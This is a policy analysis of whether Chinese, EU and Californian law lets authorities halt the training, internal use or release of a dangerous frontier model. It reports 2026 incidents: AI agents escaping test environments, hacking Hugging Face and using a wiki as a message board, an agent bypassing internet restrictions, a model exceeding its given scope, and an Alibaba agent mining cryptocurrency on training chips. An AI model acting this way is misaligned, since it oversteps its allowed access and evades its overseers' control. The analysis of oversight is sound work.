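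Under Article 58, a provincial or national department that finds a relatively significant security risk in a network may summon the head of the company for an interview, even if no incident has occurred, and the company must make the required changes. A poorly protected cluster holding M's weights could meet that test. The article is harder to apply to a well-protected model that gives good advice on making a pathogen, because the danger then comes from what the model can do, not from the security of the network.

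The penalties are modest for a company that can afford a frontier model. The maximum fine for a network operator that neglects its basic security duties is 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million at the exchange rate in CSET's translation), and it applies only when the consequences are exceptionally severe. Other articles provide for suspending a company's business for offences such as selling uncertified security equipment, but the article on these duties does not. This suggests that the drafters left suspension out deliberately.

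One article expressly requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to stop using network products or services that should have passed a national security review but did not. The review covers products that the operator procures, so the article could apply to a power company that bought an assistant built on M, but not to the developer's own use of M, which it did not buy.

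The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which seems broad enough to include M's weights. If the developer failed to protect the weights and thieves copied them, a regulator could treat the theft as a serious data breach. Article 45 allows the regulator to suspend the business concerned, close the whole company temporarily or revoke its licence. Closing the company would stop training, internal use and release, but the legal ground would be the security failure, and the company could reopen once it had fixed that failure.

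The same law provides for national security reviews of data processing, whose decisions are final. The CAC used its related power of cybersecurity review against the ride-hailing company DiDi in July 2021. It stopped DiDi from registering new users during the review, and then ordered app stores to remove the app. Existing customers could keep using the service. The case shows how quickly Chinese regulators can restrict a business, but they acted against a service offered to the public and its handling of data, not against research.

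China's National Security Law of 2015 is broader still. Article 59 calls for reviews of foreign investment, key technologies, internet products and other major activities that may affect national security. A frontier training run could plausibly be such an activity, but the article does not set out a procedure for reviewing one or list the orders that could follow. An authority would need more specific rules to show that it had a clear power over M.

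Emergency law specifies the available orders more clearly. Under the 2024 version, the government leading the response to an accident could restrict the use of equipment, close premises and stop business activities that might make the harm worse. In a public security incident, it could also control equipment and the electricity supply in the area. Any of these orders could shut down a data centre. But the law deals with sudden events, so a model actively attacking hospitals would qualify much more easily than a worrying test result in month 3, before anything had happened outside the laboratory.

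### Proposed export controls

China has also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of some large models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The restrictions would cover models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and safety. Important data is, broadly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

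If M met these conditions, its developer could need a licence to send the weights to engineers in another country, even for internal use. The proposal treats running a covered model abroad as an export, so it could affect a model released only to foreign customers, which the Interim Measures do not cover. Companies using their own servers abroad might qualify for automatic licences, and the proposal exempts open-source technology that is already public.

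A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. But a refusal would stop only the transfer, so the developer could continue to train M in Shanghai and let its staff there use it.

### Guidance and draft AI laws

Several official documents discuss dangerous AI but don't give anyone the power to stop it. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, discusses the risk of people losing control of advanced systems and recommends safeguards. Companies can use it to design tests, and regulators may draw on it when they write rules or standards. Ignoring it is not in itself an offence, and an order to stop training would have to be based on a law.

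Academic drafts go further than current law. In 2023 a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law with a "negative list" of high-risk products and services. Companies would need a licence to develop them as well as to offer them. If a planned model was on the list, an authority could therefore refuse permission before training started.

Another group of scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in March 2024. It covers development as well as supply and use, and adds duties for "critical AI", which can include general-purpose models above certain levels of computing power. This criterion resembles the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Both texts show that Chinese scholars have considered regulating AI before release, but neither is an official draft or indicates what the legislature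 will adopt.

Official progress has been slower. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intended to speed up AI legislation. In November, the National People's Congress Standing Committee ratified an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua lists no AI law among the statutes adopted at that session. On 4 December, Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) confirmed that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

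China's Supreme People's Court issued its first comprehensive guidance on AI disputes in September 2026. Greenberg Traurig explains that the guidance tells judges how to apply existing laws and is not itself legislation. Under the guidance, training on public personal information is generally acceptable within reasonable limits unless the person has clearly refused. The guidance could affect a lawsuit over M's training data, but it does not authorise a regulator to stop a training run because M is dangerous.

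### Informal state power

Many people think these legal details matter little because the Chinese government could stop any Chinese AI company with a phone call. The state licenses businesses, influences banks and investors, helps build data centres and can pressure executives. A founder who received a firm request from senior officials would have strong reasons to comply, whatever its legal basis.

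The best precedent for stopping research comes from biology. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Within days, the Ministry of Science and Technology said it had ordered the people involved to suspend their scientific activities, even though the present rules on ethics review did not yet exist. But the ministry acted after He Jiankui had made the experiment public, and his work had violated existing ethical guidelines, so the case does not show that officials can find and stop secret research that breaks no rule.

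Regulators have also stopped very large commercial plans at short notice. In November 2020 they summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of the payments company Ant Group. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share sale. The exchange cited changes in the regulatory environment, so the suspension combined political pressure with formal procedure. Ant's existing services continued.

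In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. If the report is right, officials can influence which hardware companies use to train models without publishing an order. But the apparent aim was to reduce dependence on American chips, not to stop companies from training a dangerous model, and they could still use other chips.

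These cases make it plausible that the Chinese leadership could halt M if it knew about the danger and considered it serious enough, but they don't show that it would. The state also wants Chinese companies to lead in AI, and different parts of government have different priorities. If Kawashima is right, resistance from companies and other ministries helped soften the CAC's draft of the Interim Measures. An official who wanted to stop M might face similar resistance, perhaps while competitors in China and the United States were still training their own models.

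Officials may also lack the information they need to act, because their informal power comes with no rules on which test results a developer must report, or when. If engineers discovered in month 3 that M could copy itself to other computers, the officials able to stop the run might hear nothing until an employee complained or something went wrong. The ethics measures create some reporting duties, but a company that wrongly decided its project needed no review might never report anything under them.

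A legal power would also normally state what triggers an order, who can issue it and how the company can challenge it. A phone call may leave no written decision to challenge in court. Officials could stop a harmless project for political reasons, or let a dangerous one continue because its developer had influential friends. They could also press a company to keep training a model that its staff wanted to pause. Foreign governments would struggle to verify that a halt had taken place or was still in force a week later.

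## Both laws applied to unreleased models in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. No European or Chinese authority is known to have ordered these steps. Three cases show how far the authorities' powers would have reached: an attack by OpenAI's agents, the shelved model, and an agent that misused chips during training and was linked to the Chinese company Alibaba.

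### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards because it expected the agents to stay in an isolated test environment. The models behind the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more powerful unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. The agents completed much of the break-in within 13 hours.

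The test began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had known since late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that it let the evaluation continue.

Outsiders noticed other activity that spring without knowing its full extent. RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, blocked new sign-ups for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they had only done harmless tasks and gathered public information. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's also used a German wiki for developers as a message board. Four security researchers counted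 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

The European Commission could not demand information about any of this at the time, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August, so it depended on what OpenAI chose to report. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before going public, as had Anthropic, which had found similar incidents in its own tests. OpenAI's staff had seen the first warning signs weeks before the company informed the Commission.

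Whether OpenAI had to report sooner depends partly on which model was involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. It is easier to argue for a duty to report when a released model takes part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it was not yet that model's provider.

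Whether an incident must be reported also depends on how serious it is, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act is unclear about the threshold. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a report as required, which is more definite than the Act supports.

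If the same events happened in 2027, when the Commission has its powers, it could ask OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluate the model and, on the broader reading of Article 93, request a pause in testing until OpenAI had secured the environment. A request about the unreleased model would depend on the weakest reading of that article. Restricting sales of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have stopped an internal test at OpenAI.

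The Commission would also have had very little time. According to OpenAI's report, the models were on the internet on 26 May, 44 days before the July test began. That is long enough to request information, but probably too short to also hold talks and carry out an evaluation. Once the attack had begun, only OpenAI or Hugging Face could realistically have stopped it.

A Chinese authority would have had a stronger legal basis if the developer and its servers had been in China. The Interim Measures would not have applied to an internal test, but the Cybersecurity Law requires a network operator to remove the danger after an incident. Officials could have asked the company to disconnect the agents in May if they had known about the agents.

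### What the Commission did

By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions covered safety, security and training. Some accounts date the requests to 29 August, but that seems to be the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed them.

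In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not name the Chinese companies.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The AI Act's scientific panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment and security. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va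 enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

These questions cover tests of unreleased models, but that does not show that the companies had a legal duty to answer all of them. Both companies sell models in the EU, so they have reason to cooperate anyway. According to Hardwareluxx, it is not public whether the Commission used simple requests or formal decisions.

The Commission's statements about testing are hard to reconcile. In September it told Soares that duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. In October an official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, expects this broad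 interpretation to lead to legal disputes. Perhaps the Commission means that the duties exist throughout but that it will enforce them only after a model leaves the test environment.

The Act's wording gives the official's test little support. A developer whose agent breaks out has not supplied it to anyone, so it is hard to argue that the model has been placed on the market. The Commission could instead argue that the developer's test became real-world testing, which Article 2(8) does not exclude, but an accident hardly tests a system for its intended purpose. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office's powers cover a model that its developer is still testing.

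A case based on the companies' marketed models would be easier. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

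Such proceedings could end in a fine. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* puts the maximum for OpenAI at just under €400 million, based on 2025 figures, and reports that Brussels was not discussing a market ban. By early December the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach or any order against training, internal use or release.

### Pauses that the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile paused several activities themselves. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI began a wider pause in September after an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

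| Date reported | What stopped | Kind of halt | When it ended or would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Training | After two weeks; on 28 August for the largest run |
| 31 August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its higher-risk training environments | Testing and training | After several weeks for the training environments |
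| 25 September | OpenAI's other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Training, testing and probably internal use | When OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No date reported |

The September pause is the broadest because OpenAI included "inference with tool-use", which means running a finished model that can act through software. This would naturally cover much of its engineers' own use, so OpenAI stopped more than the Commission clearly had the power to order.

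The companies made these decisions voluntarily, although regulators and the public were watching closely. Nobody outside OpenAI set the conditions for resuming or had an evident right to object if it resumed too soon. The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, also leaves the decision to stop to them.

The only government order in these accounts restricted access to models abroad and did not stop anyone from training them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait months to test the most important models because the United States had temporarily stopped their export, according to ZDFheute.

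### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, from which it had trained this version, for further training.

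How much the Commission could have learned about GPT-6.1 depends on whether it came from the same large pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing on 3 September. The version number does not show whether it did. If the two shared a run, the Commission would treat them as one model and could have requested the test results or evaluated the new version. If GPT-6.1 came from a new run, it was a separate model that OpenAI had never marketed, and the company could dispute whether it had to do more than notify the Commission, or whether it had to notify the Commission at all.

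The Commission would have struggled to justify an order blocking the release, even if OpenAI had wanted to release the model. An interim order requires an apparent infringement, and a bad test result is not one. A provider that tests a model and then withholds it is reducing systemic risk, as Article 55 requires. The Commission would have had a better case if OpenAI had tried to release the model without adequate safeguards.

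The Commission would find it even harder to order a stop to further training of the base model. If the base model was part of the same model as GPT-6 Astra, the Commission could have evaluated it and requested a short pause as mitigation. Otherwise, the Commission had no clear power to do so. The same distinction applies to an order to stop OpenAI's engineers from using GPT-6.1, unless their use had itself placed GPT-6.1 on the market.

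Virkkunen told dpa in October that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers the system very dangerous. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 met that standard, but the standard does not cover what a company does with a system it keeps off the market.

Under Chinese law, a developer that similarly cancelled a launch would have no reason to complete its filing with the CAC, so the agency might never see the test results. Only the company's own ethics committee would be likely to review further training.

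### An Alibaba-affiliated agent that used chips without permission

*Let It Flow*, a technical paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, describes an incident during the training of an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged unusual traffic from the training servers. The researchers traced it to the agent, which had used some of the servers' chips to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. The case became widely known in early 2026.

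The account comes from the developers, who had access to the training records. No outside investigation has confirmed it, but the developers had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. ROME was small compared with the leading laboratories' models, and the damage seems to have been limited to wasted computing power and a security risk.

The Interim Measures did not cover this incident if the agent served nobody outside the organisation. Officials could still have learned about it through China's cybersecurity incident reporting rules. Since November 2025, these have required network operators to report more serious incidents within hours. An agent that wastes its developer's own chips may not be serious enough to report. In that case, the authorities might have learned about ROME only when the researchers published their paper.

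If the authorities had known earlier, they could have used the Cybersecurity Law to make the operator remove the danger, and pausing the training run would have been a natural way to do that. They could have terminated the project under the law on scientific progress only if the research endangered security or the public interest and also involved public funding or illegal gains. An official might have called the cryptocurrency an illegal gain, but an accident that nobody authorised is a weak basis for ending a research project.

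No Chinese regulator has publicly announced an investigation or an order over ROME, though officials may have contacted Alibaba privately. The Brussels Times also mentions a similar case at the Chinese company Moonshot, but gives no date or description from which to judge how the law would apply.

In the EU, Article 2(8) would probably have excluded ROME's training from the AI Act. The agent did not affect the EU market, so the Commission official's test would not have brought it within the Act either. Because ROME was small, the systemic-risk duties would probably not have applied even after release.

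### California's rule on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models, a point disputed in Europe. The law applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from their own use of a model. They must also send summaries of their assessments of the risks from that use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

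Zhang Ying (2026) points out in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, that computing power used to retrain a model also counts towards the law's threshold. A company could therefore come under the law by continuing to train a model it never releases.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California's lawyers could argue that the attack fit this category, but OpenAI could reply that it happened during a hacking test.

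SB 53 does not expressly empower any authority to stop internal use. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but cannot order a company to switch off a model. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, far below the EU's maximum. He might also ask a court for an injunction under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but a developer that followed its framework could argue that it had broken no law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have expressly allowed injunctions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

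California can still investigate, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that he was examining the Hugging Face incident, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico. If SB 53 had applied in the EU, the Commission would have had a clear right to information about internal use but still no power to stop that use.

### Proposals for a power to stop

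The most modest proposal is to clarify the Commission's existing powers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should define which mitigation measures they can require, and suggested restricting a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. Restricting access would address the kind of escape that happened at OpenAI while letting most training continue. It would help less with a model that is dangerous because of the research it does inside the company. Guidance also cannot give the Commission a power that Article 93 lacks.

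Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, believes the Commission has the necessary powers but needs more staff, expertise and political support. He wants clearer rules and dissuasive fines instead of bans on research. However, he describes a power to restrict or recall "dangerous models placed on the EU market", and more staff alone would not extend that power to unreleased models.

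Zhang Ying expects lawmakers to create a category of "quasi-provider" for companies that are still training or testing a model. These companies would have to monitor the model's reasoning, isolate it from outside networks and report security incidents. Developers could then no longer argue that they have no duties until they release a model. She notes that Illinois has moved in this direction. Its AI safety law lists development among the activities it covers and requires annual outside audits, although its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

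Lawmakers could then give an authority the power to briefly suspend a training run or internal use. The trigger might be an escape, a theft of weights or a failed test for a capability named in advance. The order would have to take effect within days to be useful against a run like Model M's, with a court reviewing it soon afterwards. China could add a similar power to its ethics rules.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have proposed a looser approach, with industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight and greater coordination on the pace of development, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). Companies know their systems best and can update standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. But under these standards, companies would still decide whether to halt training or internal use.

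The most immediate objection to letting authorities halt training is the cost. Model M trains on 50,000 chips, so at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a pause would leave $2.4 million of computing power idle each day, or about $34 million over two weeks. The developer would also fall behind its competitors. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a company can survive such a delay, and training can resume from a saved checkpoint. But OpenAI chose when to pause. An authority that mistakenly stopped a safe model would impose the same losses with no safety benefit, so the law might have to provide compensation.

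Research freedom is a harder problem because scientists sometimes have to produce dangerous behaviour to study it. A broad power to halt training could stop safety researchers from training a deceptive model in a contained experiment. Lawmakers could limit the power to training runs above a computing threshold, which would exclude most universities but also an agent as small as ROME. A power triggered by an escape would cover ROME, but the authority could then act only after containment had failed.

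Even a well-drafted EU power would affect companies unequally. A laboratory that trained in Paris would have to obey or leave, whereas M's developer could ignore an order against its data centres outside the EU unless it feared for its European sales. Some laboratories might move their training abroad, and Europe would then lose investment and the Commission would have less information. The objection is weaker for internal use by staff in the EU, where the authority could enforce an order, although the company could give the same work to engineers elsewhere.

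Political pressure could also make an order less likely. According to ZDFheute, an EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tensions with Washington. Governments could reduce the incentive to relocate by agreeing on common triggers for a halt. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. Governments that made such an agreement would still need a way to check that a halted run had stopped, and each would have to let outsiders inspect data centres it regards as strategic.
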